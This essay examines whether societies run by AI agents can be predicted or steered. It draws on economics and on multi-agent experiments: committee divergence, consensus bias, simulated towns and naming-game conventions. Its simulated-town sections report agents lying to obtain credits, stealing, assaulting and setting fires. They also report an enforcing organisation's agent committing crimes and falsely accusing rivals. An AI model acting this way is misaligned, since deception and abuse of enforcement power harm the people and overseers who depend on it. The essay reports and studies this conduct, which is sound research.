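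This person learns the little he needs to know about everyone else from prices. If a source of tin disappears, tin costs more, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose. Hayek also warned economists not to conclude from steady totals that an economy runs itself. Supplies stay steady because one firm steps in as soon as another fails to deliver. A planner who looked only at the totals might get rid of the people whose daily adjustments kept supplies steady.

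Hayek was writing about planners who direct production, which takes far more detailed knowledge than steering a society does. People can write a constitution without knowing which steamers are half empty. But they still need to hear about new problems, which often appear locally first. The district's shopkeepers would notice customers buying less long before the lending agent's data showed weaker incomes.

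A second form of the objection concerns computing power. Helbing (2015), in *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems*, argues that as people connect more of the world, its complexity grows faster than the amount of data and much faster than processing power. Central control would then become harder over time, even as computers improved. The blog FuturICT (2015) gives the example of traffic lights, which no supercomputer can perfectly optimise across a big city in real time. If each light is either red or green, 60 lights have about 10^18 possible settings. A computer that checks 10^18 settings a second would need about a second for 60 lights, but about 40,000 years for 100. Doubling its speed would let it handle only one more light in the same time.

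This rules out perfect control, but steering doesn't need to be perfect. Engineers don't check every setting, and a city doesn't need the best one to avoid gridlock. Helbing also doesn't measure how fast complexity grows, and the rate depends on what he means by complexity. If he means the number of pairs of agents that can affect each other, computing power only has to quadruple when the number of agents doubles. But no realistic increase is enough if he means the number of combinations of everything the agents might do.

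Two of his other points are harder to answer. A planner with more data than anyone can process has to choose what to look at, and *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015) warns that a central planner may overlook the variables that matter. The city's planners might track every loan but never record that the district's only bus to the factories had stopped running. And in Edge's *Society Is Not A Machine, Optimization Not The Right Paradigm!*, Helbing points out that people disagree about whether a planner should aim for income, sustainability, long life or happiness, which data can't settle.

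Helbing still thinks people can influence societies, by changing how the parts of a system interact and by dividing it into modules so that failures spread less easily. For example, driver-assistance systems that respond to nearby cars can prevent traffic jams that no central controller could. Changing interactions in this way is also a form of steering, and *The Choice Transition* allows for many choosers. The objection is therefore much stronger against a single planner who tries to manage everything than against people who choose the rules and leave the details to others.

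### Can AI gather what people know?

Some economists now think that AI weakens Hayek's argument. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can turn local knowledge into data that a head office can store and copy. It can read old records, learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts of their work, and find patterns that no human would notice. It can also take in far more information at once than a human manager can.

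Their model compares a chain whose head office owns all the cafés with one in which each manager owns a café. Managers put effort into learning what their customers like. If only a manager can use this knowledge, as in Hayek's case, the manager should own the café. The café's ovens are useless to head office without the knowledge, and a manager who owns them gains more from learning what customers like.

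Once AI can transfer the knowledge, the result depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when head office coordinates the cafés. The second, α, is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could still get without head office. If there are *N* cafés, all alike in this respect, and head office can process information about *K* of them, central ownership is certain to be better when

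λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If head office can keep track of only 20 of them, central ownership is better according to the formula only if coordination makes effort at least about six times as valuable. If AI lets head office keep track of all 100, coordination only has to make effort just over 20% more valuable.

Retailers moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, though firms can grow for many reasons besides better information.

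These cases show that a head office can gather a good deal of local knowledge, but steering a society is a very different task. Walmart has one goal, can see within days whether a product sells, and relies on prices set in markets it doesn't run. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise that AI still has trouble with rare situations and unusual tastes, and that laws may keep some decisions local.

Gathering knowledge is also different from producing it. Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, reads Hayek as questioning whether the data a planner needs exist in usable form at all. People often find things out only because they have a reason to look. In the model, managers who lose their cafés have one less reason to study their customers, so a head office that relies on their knowledge may have less of it to use each year. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu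 also doubts that even an extremely powerful language model could handle dispersed knowledge. But he thinks AI raises a second problem for Hayek, because the companies leading its development are centralising information. Leaving AI to the market might not keep knowledge dispersed either.

### Rivals with AI of their own

People other than a planner would also have AI. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that knowledge can also move from head offices to local businesses. A café owner with good AI could learn what head offices know about marketing and supply chains, and so do without a head office. Goldfarb sees no specific reason why only a few people should continue to control powerful AI, since personal computers and the internet spread widely.

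This makes people harder to predict for anyone trying to steer them. Suppose that a regulator can inspect only one of a bank's two loan books each month, and the bank hides its bad loans in one of them. If the regulator's AI can predict which one, the regulator catches the bank every time. A bank with equally good AI will foresee this and choose at random, and the regulator will then catch it only half the time, even with perfect knowledge of the bank's methods. Better forecasting can't improve on that, but cheaper inspection can, because a regulator that can afford to examine both books doesn't need to guess. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge the related difficulty that AI systems create new situations for other AI systems to deal with.

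MacAskill thinks one country or alliance may pull so far ahead that its rivals hardly matter. This could happen in an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A six-month lead would make a country's AI about 40% more capable than its rivals' if AI's abilities doubled every year, but 64 times as capable if they doubled every month. That country could steer the future with little resistance, but nobody could remove it from power. MacAskill therefore prefers a project run by several countries, or one country with power spread widely within it. Goldfarb's alternative, in which almost everyone has powerful AI, is dangerous in a different way, because it would put cyberattacks and advanced weapons within more people's reach.

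Rivals might instead agree on a course and have AI enforce it. In MacAskill's version, two countries would build the terms of a treaty into all their police and military AI. Each would have to verify that the other had done so by examining its models' internal workings for hidden loyalties. He thinks this is possible in principle, given future advances in research on how AI models work.

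## Do small differences grow when AI systems deliberate together?

A treaty built into two countries' AI systems would require those systems to read and answer each other's messages for decades. Lending agents that monitor one another's prices would interact in a similar way. The four views first disagree about whether a small difference, such as an odd choice of words, grows or dies out as these exchanges continue. If small differences grow, the pessimists are right that nobody can forecast the exact course of events for long. If they die out, a society run by AI might be easier to predict than a human one.

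Researchers have mostly studied this in AI committees, in which several language-model agents exchange arguments over multiple rounds and then decide together. Suppose the city's permit office replaces its single agent with a committee of five. If one agent misreads an application, the other four might correct the mistake. But they also read what the first agent wrote, so they might repeat the mistake and build on it.

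### Twenty versions of the same question

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five agents debate for 20 rounds. The 12 policy scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, each offered three options. In every round, each agent read the scenario, a table of the committee's current preferences and the most recent arguments. It then wrote its own argument and stated how strongly it favoured each option.

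In their cleanest test, the researchers removed every source of chance. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, usually picking it at random from the likely candidates. In this test, the model always picked the most likely one. It was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by 2026 standards. Running the same committee twice on the same chip produced exactly the same transcript.

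The researchers then tested 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten AI-written rephrasings and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts and options. The committees' preferences still drifted apart over the rounds in nearly every scenario, and the final decision often changed.

Shimao and colleagues score a scenario's fragility as the share of its wordings that did not lead to the most common decision. With 20 wordings and three options, the highest possible score is 0.65. Scores were especially high in four scenarios, on health, income, climate and speech. The agents were already sensitive to wording when they gave a single judgement without discussion, but discussion often made the committee's decision more sensitive, particularly in fragile scenarios.

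This test may still overstate how much discussion amplifies a difference. The agents reread the scenario in each of the 20 rounds, so a rewording has a small effect every round, not just at the start. If a phrase made one option sound slightly better at each reading, two committees given different wordings could diverge even if their discussion didn't amplify the difference.

### How fast committees drift apart

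To measure the drift, Shimao and colleagues average the five agents' preferences in each round. If one run's committee gives the three options 50%, 30% and 20% of its support, and another run's gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the distance between the two is the square root of 0.1² + 0.1², or about 0.14. The researchers average this distance over all pairs of runs, take the logarithm of the average, and fit a straight line to rounds 3 to 20. The line's slope is the divergence rate *r*. From round 3 to round 20, an exponentially growing gap is multiplied by exp(17*r*).

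The reported rates for four committee designs come from a separate test with commercial models. Each committee received the identical health scenario about 20 times, with the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, set to zero. The runs still differed, though many users would expect them to be nearly identical under these conditions.

Rounding is one likely reason. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) points out that computers can get different totals from the same numbers if they add them in a different order. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Different hardware may add in different orders.

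| Committee design | Divergence rate per round | Growth of the gap from round 3 to round 20 | Rounds for the gap to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.0221 | 1.5-fold | 31 |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 2.5-fold | 13 |
| Several models, no assigned roles | 0.0947 | 5-fold | 7 |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 2.4-fold | 13 |

The roles included a chair and agents responsible for welfare, rights, equity and security. Assigning these roles made committees built on one model less stable but made mixed committees more stable, so variety does not always cause instability.

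These rates are low compared with textbook examples of chaos. Errors in the logistic map double at every step, whereas the gap between runs of the least stable committees took seven rounds to double. If two runs differed by two percentage points in their support for an option in round 3, they would differ by about three points by round 20 at the lowest rate and ten at the highest. Either gap could change the outcome if the committee were almost evenly split, but neither would change it if one option had 80% of the support.

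Repeated runs would drift apart even without amplification. If rounding gave each committee a new small random shift in every round, and nothing amplified or corrected these shifts, the gap would grow with the square root of the number of rounds. Fitting a line to such a gap in the same way gives a rate of about 0.05 per round. Three of the four measured rates are close to that or below it, and only the mixed committee without roles is clearly above it. Shimao and colleagues accept that these repeated runs are weaker evidence of amplification than the rewording test, because background noise already makes the runs differ. The runs do show that an office using such a committee can't rely on getting the same answer if it asks the same question again.

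### Shorter memories

Shimao and colleagues also tried to make the committees more stable by shortening the agents' memory. Agents normally saw the last 15 arguments, or three rounds in a committee of five. Showing them only the last three arguments lowered the divergence rate in all four scenarios tested, and showing them only the last one lowered it in both scenarios where this was tried. Differences seem to persist and grow partly because agents can react to the same early remark repeatedly. In the traffic game, drivers who forgot faster were also less prone to chaos.

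The chair was another source of instability. It drew the arguments together in a summary, so a mistake there could influence every other agent. Removing the chair's instructions lowered the estimated divergence rate in all five scenarios tested, though the evidence was strongest in two.

A shorter memory might also make a committee forget a good argument. Shimao and colleagues did not measure whether the more stable committees made better decisions, and stability alone doesn't show that they did, because a committee that ignored its input would also be perfectly stable.

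### When one word is nearly tied with another

A follow-up in November, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), examined how a difference first enters a discussion. It again used Qwen2.5-7B with all randomness removed. The committee had to choose among three designs for universal health coverage under a spending cap. At selected points in the text, the researchers made a single small change to the model's internal state and checked whether any of the next ten words or word fragments changed.

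The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials when the model's two most likely words were nearly tied, and in none of 2,560 when one word was clearly ahead. A push meant to narrow the most likely word's lead changed the text 43% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an equally strong push in the opposite direction.

Many of these pushes were large. More than half of the 604 changes came from the strongest push, which was as large as the internal state. One trial in eight was a check with no push. Among pushes of at most a tenth of the state's size, about 4% changed the text at near-ties. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai describe the pushes as stress tests that do not represent the disturbances a working system would encounter.

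They then let 15 of the altered discussions continue to the end. The text remained different in all 15. In four, a preference or decision also changed, and in three of those the committee reached a different final decision. When the researchers reran discussions without a push, the rest came out exactly the same. Because the push happened only once, this test avoids the problem of the reread scenario and shows that a single changed word can alter a decision. It doesn't show how often that happens, since the researchers chose which discussions to continue.

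The near-ties also suggest why the smooth exponential formula may fit committees badly. Some differences are too small to change a word of the transcript, but a slightly larger one can redirect the discussion at once. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) reports a similar pattern inside single models that reason step by step. Nearby runs separated in sudden jumps, although they stayed within a limited range.

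### Is interaction to blame?

A committee's instability may come from its members, since a single model can reach different conclusions from the same data. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had single agents analyse the same financial data more than once. For three newer models, the chance that two runs disagreed was between 12% and 20%. Qwen3-32B, a smaller and older model, was much less consistent. In data with nothing to find, its three runs all agreed in 45% of cases, compared with 70% to 85% for the newer models. Better models may therefore make committees more stable, though the newer models' disagreements suggest that some instability would remain.

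To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers need to make the same small change with and without a responsive partner. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the game the two banks faced when they dropped human review. The researchers described an agent's strategic personality in either plain or more descriptive wording, keeping the content the same. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98% of the time with the plain wording and 23% with the descriptive wording.

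The change in style shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points when it played against simple programs with fixed strategies, compared with 75 when the two copies responded to each other. Interaction also amplified the effect by 46 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 29 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 9 points for DeepSeek's model. Presenting the history of the game differently shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 6 points.

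Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents over 15 rounds. When they rewrote the agents' personalities as prose instead of bullet points, GPT-5.2 agents still chose the same kind of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time. But they directed it at the same target only 55% of the time and interacted more with agents who held different views, a change that an auditor counting only posts and replies would have missed.

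These results show that interaction can magnify the effect of a designer's trivial choice. Because that choice stays in place throughout the simulation, the results aren't evidence that a tiny gap grows exponentially.

An experiment with a much weaker model shows that a partner can change an agent's behaviour even without responding to it. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (August 2026), Li, Huo and Johnson connected two copies of GPT-2 for 200 rounds. One copy, the "boss", sent messages to the other, the subordinate, but ignored its replies. When each copy ran alone, one type of output made up about 4% of its rounds. In the subordinate, this rose to about 25%, although the boss hardly ever produced that type of output. Recorded output from another copy had much the same effect as a live boss, so the change did not require a feedback loop.

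The order of messages also mattered. When first asked whether vaccines are bad, the subordinate answered that they were good, but when the same question followed four about hurting people, it answered that they were bad. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and this version has 124 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as Qwen2.5-7B, and was not trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues did not measure a divergence rate, and results from an agent this limited are weak evidence of how current agents would behave.

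### Conversations that end in the same place

In other experiments, conversations between AI systems settled into predictable patterns. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, to track where the conversation was heading. Conversations between two copies of a model moved towards a final region of meaning and style typical of that model. This region behaved like an attractor, in that conversations returned to it when the researchers repeated them.

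When two different models talked, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each talked to its own copy. Claude Haiku moved least and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's 2025 report that in more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models went from philosophy to expressions of gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state.

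However, discussions that converge on the same style can still end in different decisions. During a debate, some of the models softened their positions, some reversed them and others kept them. A permit committee could sound the same in every run but approve the building in only half of them.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, offer an explanation for convergence in opinions. They had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from symptoms over five rounds of discussion, with each agent hearing from one neighbour. They suggest that each agent has a hidden anchor, an opinion that keeps pulling it back whatever the others say. In their model,

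next opinion = opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − opinion) + β × (anchor − opinion)

where α is the neighbour's pull and β the anchor's. This model implies that differences shrink. Suppose that two runs have the same anchors but different starting opinions, and that β is the same for all three agents. In the group's average opinion, the neighbours' pulls cancel out, because each agent influences exactly one other. The gap between the two runs' averages is then multiplied by 1 − β in each round. Pokharel and Dantu estimate β at about 0.34, so only an eighth of the original gap would remain after five rounds.

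Rewording the question might move the anchors. The gap between the runs would then grow only until it matched the gap between the anchors. This could explain some of the drift in the rewording test without sensitive dependence. A committee's decisions might therefore depend on how the question is worded even if the effect of where the committee started fades.

The evidence for anchors is weak. In runs that Pokharel and Dantu had not used for fitting, the fitted model with anchors clearly outperformed simpler averaging rules for only one of three language models, Llama-3.1-70B. The anchors did not move Llama's groups towards the right diagnosis either. Those groups reached it 43% of the time, compared with 57% for the other two models.

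Larger groups provide stronger evidence that starting opinions can fade. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had networks of 20 agents discuss subjects such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Disagreement within a network shrank roughly exponentially, and the final opinion depended mostly on the subject and the model's own leanings. A standard formula that averages the agents' starting opinions predicted the correct outcome out of three only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups tended to end up against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most of their agents started on the other side.

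### Agreement inside a committee

A committee can become unanimous in every run and still reach different decisions in different runs, so such agreement does not prove that small differences die out. Shimao and colleagues measured differences between runs, whereas many of the studies that find convergence measure differences between members of one group.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave questions to groups of three copies of the same model. After 12 rounds of debate, 94% to 99% of the groups that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the agents spent the same number of rounds reconsidering alone. In shorter debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, the original majority won between 73% and 83% of the time. A single agent's first answer can decide which side has that majority, so a small early difference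 could determine the outcome even as disagreement disappears.

Agreement of this kind is also weak evidence that the answer is right. By the end of the long debates, the three agents' errors overlapped so much that their votes carried about as much information as one independent vote. Debate improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a simple vote at the start, and it made unanimous wrong answers 3 to 7 points more common than having each agent reconsider alone. If the permit office left unanimous decisions unchecked, it would skip some of the checks it needed most.

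### From committees to societies

The size of a group may determine whether early accidents matter. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which agents meet in random pairs and each choose one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. To simulate large populations, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history.

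In small groups, a word that got ahead by chance often won. As the population grew, one word won increasingly often, and beyond a certain size it won every time. With GPT-4o agents and one pair of words, it won 63% of the time, then 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the population grew. Chance matters less in a large population because random choices average out. If everyone chose by tossing a coin, each word's share would typically differ from 50% by 16 percentage points in a group of ten and by half a point in a population of 10,000.

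So a society of many similar agents could be more predictable than a committee of five. But the size needed for this predictability ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, and a few large populations never settled on a word. Populations could also settle on a word that individual agents initially disfavoured, in which case testing agents one at a time would have given the wrong forecast.

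A predictable outcome can also be bad. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing from another agent, then simulated populations of 10,000 agents. With four of the eight models, the population became confident in false claims however the agents were connected. A slight tendency to agree is enough to cause this. If each round raised average confidence by one percentage point, the population would approach certainty whatever its starting opinions, after 80 rounds if it started at 20% and after 50 if it started at 50%.

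Such a forecast holds only while the agents and their settings stay the same. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that in groups of six identical agents, changing the temperature by about 0.1 could tip the group into a shared bias, for example in its investment advice. A society near such a tipping point might look stable for years and then shift after a routine software update.

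These experiments give pessimists evidence that discussion among AI systems sometimes magnifies small differences, even when chance is removed, but not that an AI-run society would be chaotic. Shimao and colleagues say they have not proved chaos, and 20 rounds could not prove it. The distance they measure cannot exceed about 1.4, so its growth must eventually stop. The most tightly controlled tests used a model with 7 billion parameters, and no committee faced the consequences of its decisions. A lending agent that approves bad loans eventually sees borrowers default, which might correct a mistake that discussion alone would preserve.

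The instability also depends on the committee's design, which gives people a way to steer it. The permit office could shorten its agents' memories, or put each application to the committee in several wordings and send it to a human if the answers disagree. If 30% of rewordings would change a decision, trying five would reveal the problem about 83% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. The office can do this because it controls all five agents, whereas the city's lending agents belong to rival banks.

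## Can the fate of a simulated AI society be foreseen or changed?

Unlike a permit committee, which finishes its work when it reaches a decision, the city's agents would carry on for years, earning money, keeping or breaking rules and building up a history with one another. Researchers have begun to simulate small societies of such agents, run them for days and compare how they end. If the same kind of society keeps ending the same way, someone could predict its outcome without being able to predict what each agent will do on a given day.

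### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten AI agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The town had more than 40 places, including a town hall and a police station, and the agents received real news and New York's weather. Each agent had a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and kept a diary and notes on its relationships. Each agent's energy fell over time, and an agent with none left died, meaning it stopped running. Agents could propose laws at the town hall, and a proposal passed with 70% of the vote. A constitution banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but nothing enforced it.

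The five copies of the town had identical rules, roles and starting conditions, and differed only in the language model behind the agents. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used all four.

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crime rose steadily to the end |
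| Mixed | 3 | 237 | Crime rose quickly, then levelled off |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Nobody ever voted |

The crime totals for Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini come from 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. The article reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, while Akkil and colleagues count 237 punches, thefts and fires there, so its other totals may also use a broader definition of crime.

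The Claude town was less of a model democracy than its record suggests. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. The town also had more confirmed lies than any other town. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits, the town's money, by claiming to have none when records showed it had some.

Crime figures would not have predicted which towns survived. The Gemini town had the most crime but no deaths, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and all died. 虎嗅网 reports that they kept discussing how to cooperate but never earned a living. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) examined the published logs and concluded that the deaths seemed to come from lack of energy, not from violence.

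In the mixed town, the survivors tried to reverse the decline. The town hall approved creating a new agent called Lux, and two survivors published a letter welcoming it, but Lux never appeared.

### How early could an observer have known?

Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town several times and reported that its general outcome was the same each time, although the numbers varied. They found that the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, and suggested that people could use early signs to forecast how a society will end.

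They did not test such a forecast, and one made after the first week would have come too late to predict the outcome in two of the five towns. The Grok agents were all dead by the fourth day and the GPT-5-mini agents, according to 虎嗅网, by the seventh.

The published figures describe one representative run per town, and Akkil and colleagues do not say how many other runs there were. The number matters because a small set of runs can miss a less common outcome. If one run in five ended differently from the rest, three runs would all show the usual outcome 51% of the time, and ten runs would all show it 11% of the time.

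Having ten agents in each town does not make up for having few runs. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave identical copies of a model different notes about a budget. Some groups of eight then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, while others did not talk. Talking shifted their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire by about 0.18 points per trait more than the notes alone did. Copies that spent as long writing by themselves shifted about three quarters as much, so conversation was only part of the cause. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a group whose members have interacted counts as one observation. Under a standard formula, *n* agents whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 1.8 independent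 ones. In four of the five towns, either everyone lived or everyone died, so the ten agents in each of those towns count as one.

Akkil and colleagues call the outcomes attractors, but they never tried different starting points. Their results are evidence that a given model tends to produce the same outcome under the same conditions. That could help a forecaster who has already watched a model run a town, but it is much less help with a new model. All four models in the study were cheaper versions that newer ones have since surpassed, and the Grok model is no longer available.

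### The same models in other company

Results from the mixed town give some reason to doubt that a regulator could test each model separately instead of simulating whole societies. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. The Gemini agents' rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on the agents around it.

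Grok's behavior changed greatly, but the presence of other models may not fully explain the change. Each model ran only two or three of the ten characters in the mixed town, and the characters differed. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes there, while a third, Anchor, committed three. Grok may have been given peaceful characters. Rotating the models among the characters would show how much of the change the other models caused.

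The evidence that badly behaved companions corrupted Claude is even weaker. 虎嗅网 writes that the Claude agents learned to steal and intimidate in order to survive, but Akkil and colleagues count three crimes by Claude agents in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent.

### What happened when someone enforced the rules

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town in November 2026 from the published prompts and logs, since its software was not public. Their version was smaller, with 39 tools instead of more than 120, and ran for two or three simulated days with a faster clock. All ten agents used a newer Grok model. They completed 79 main runs and 16 pilots. During the pilots they adjusted the town until it became violent, so the violence does not confirm the earlier result, and the variation between runs is more informative.

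A town counted as collapsed if fewer than five of its ten agents were alive at the end. In the first study, 8 of 21 towns collapsed, and the number of survivors ranged from two to seven. Three of those towns ran under identical conditions, with no enforcement and no signed record of what agents did. Two collapsed with four crimes between them, while the third had 33 crimes and did not collapse. Crime varied even more in the second study, where five towns with the same rules had 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes. These results fit badly with the claim that identical towns share a general outcome, although the model and the town both differed from the originals.

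The second study compared two ways to enforce the law. Under prevention, the software blocked every criminal action. Under punishment, a crime took effect, and the offender was penalized if another agent reported it and the report was proved. In one version of punishment, the proof might fail, as it often does in human courts. In the other, a signed record of every action proved any accurate report.

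| Rule | Crimes in five runs | By Anchor | By the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 249 | 18 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 | 251 | 9 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when they could be punished, and fewer still when proof was certain, but Anchor committed more. It had been instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. In a third study, which made crimes easier to report, Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments, and punished agents typically committed their next crime one simulated hour later. Anchor's instructions affected the town's crime rate more than the justice system did. Their effect varies by model, though, since Anchor committed only three crimes in the mixed town, where it ran on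 Gemini.

Prevention stopped crime but did not guarantee a town's survival. In the first study, one of the three towns with full prevention still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy, although some had credits they could have spent on recharging. The researchers then changed the economy so that an agent with credits recharged automatically when its energy reached zero. None of the next five towns with prevention collapsed. In the final study's 20 runs, no town lost more than four agents, though these runs lasted two days instead of three. The designers could therefore steer both crime and survival, but they needed a different rule for each.

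It also mattered who enforced the rules. In the final study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes in five runs. When it favoured its own side, one of its agents committed 71 crimes. It upheld none of the 42 complaints from agents, but all 55 of its own false accusations against the other organisations' agents. Having every organisation check every action for itself prevented both the crimes and the false convictions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system that made these checks possible, so they have an interest in the result, but they published their plans in advance and reported every run.

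The victims did little to correct the injustice. Agents of the two honest organisations made 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. They could have proposed expelling the offender, but nobody did. Two days may be too short for a rebellion, but these results give little reason to hope that a society of AI agents would correct itself.

Designers can also change a society by changing its agents' goals. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small models earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it on every word they generated. In some groups each agent aimed to maximise its own energy, and in others the total energy of all five. With the shared goal, agents chose different jobs and gave energy to revive agents that had run out, sometimes shutting themselves down as a result.

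### How a population agrees on a word

Most of a society's habits form without anyone designing them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether AI agents also develop shared habits without a leader. It used a naming game much like the one in the group-size experiments, in which randomly paired agents score points when their choices match. In this version, 24 agents chose from a list of ten letters, and none was told that it belonged to a population.

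Every population ended up using a single letter. With three of the four language models, populations did so within 15 rounds, and populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. So a forecaster could have predicted that a convention would form.

Predicting which letter a population would settle on was harder. Some letters won more often than others even when individual agents showed no preference in their first choice. The bias came from how agents reacted to the results of earlier meetings. In one test with the letters M and Q, agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents with no history would not reveal this difference, but over many meetings it pushed whole populations towards M.

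*ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reran the experiment with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents picked M 68% of the time on their first move, and their reactions to past failures also favoured M, yet only 7 of 20 populations settled on it. If each population had had a 68% chance of settling on M, seven or fewer would have done so only about once in 400 repetitions of the experiment. The result doesn't show that populations preferred Q, though, since a fair coin gives seven or fewer heads in 20 tosses about 13% of the time.

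Downes and colleagues then changed one instruction. In the original experiment, the model acts as an outside observer who predicts what a player will do. When they addressed it as the player instead, all 20 populations settled on M, and did so three times as fast, even though individual agents' preference for M fell to 59%. Someone who tested agents one at a time would have expected the change to make M less likely to win.

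### The minority that can overturn a convention

Once a population has agreed, its convention usually lasts. Flint Ashery and colleagues tried to overturn it by adding agents that always used the other letter. These committed agents changed little until their number passed a threshold, when the whole population switched.

A simplified model shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose that ordinary agents use whichever word most of their last five partners used, and that a share *c* of a large population is committed to a new word. If a share *f* of all agents currently uses the new word, then

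next *f* = c + (1 − c) × (chance that at least 3 of 5 partners used it)

With *c* at 16%, the new word spreads to about 23% of the population and stops there. With *c* at 17%, it eventually spreads to everyone. An observer who saw the new word stuck at 23% might wrongly conclude that the old convention was secure, when raising *c* by one percentage point would overturn it.

The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention also depends on how much agents like each word. If they adopt the new word as soon as two of their last five partners have used it, a minority of 3% is enough. If they wait until four have, it takes about 40%. Flint Ashery and colleagues similarly found that it took a larger minority to overturn the letter that tended to win initially.

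In human experiments, a group switches once about a quarter of its members are committed. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, was able to estimate this threshold for seven small open models. With two of them, the population switched when 20% of agents were committed, and the other five needed 30% or 40%. With two further models, 40% was not enough.

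Such thresholds make a society steerable, though not necessarily by the public. A company that supplied a fifth of the city's agents might be able to change how all of them behaved. But real habits may be harder to change, because a bank that copied its rivals' lending terms could lose money, whereas an agent loses nothing by switching letters.

### Had the models read about the experiment?

Language models learn from published research, including research on naming games. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might therefore recognise the game and reproduce its known result. They also argued that agreement was trivial, because agents keep a word that has worked.

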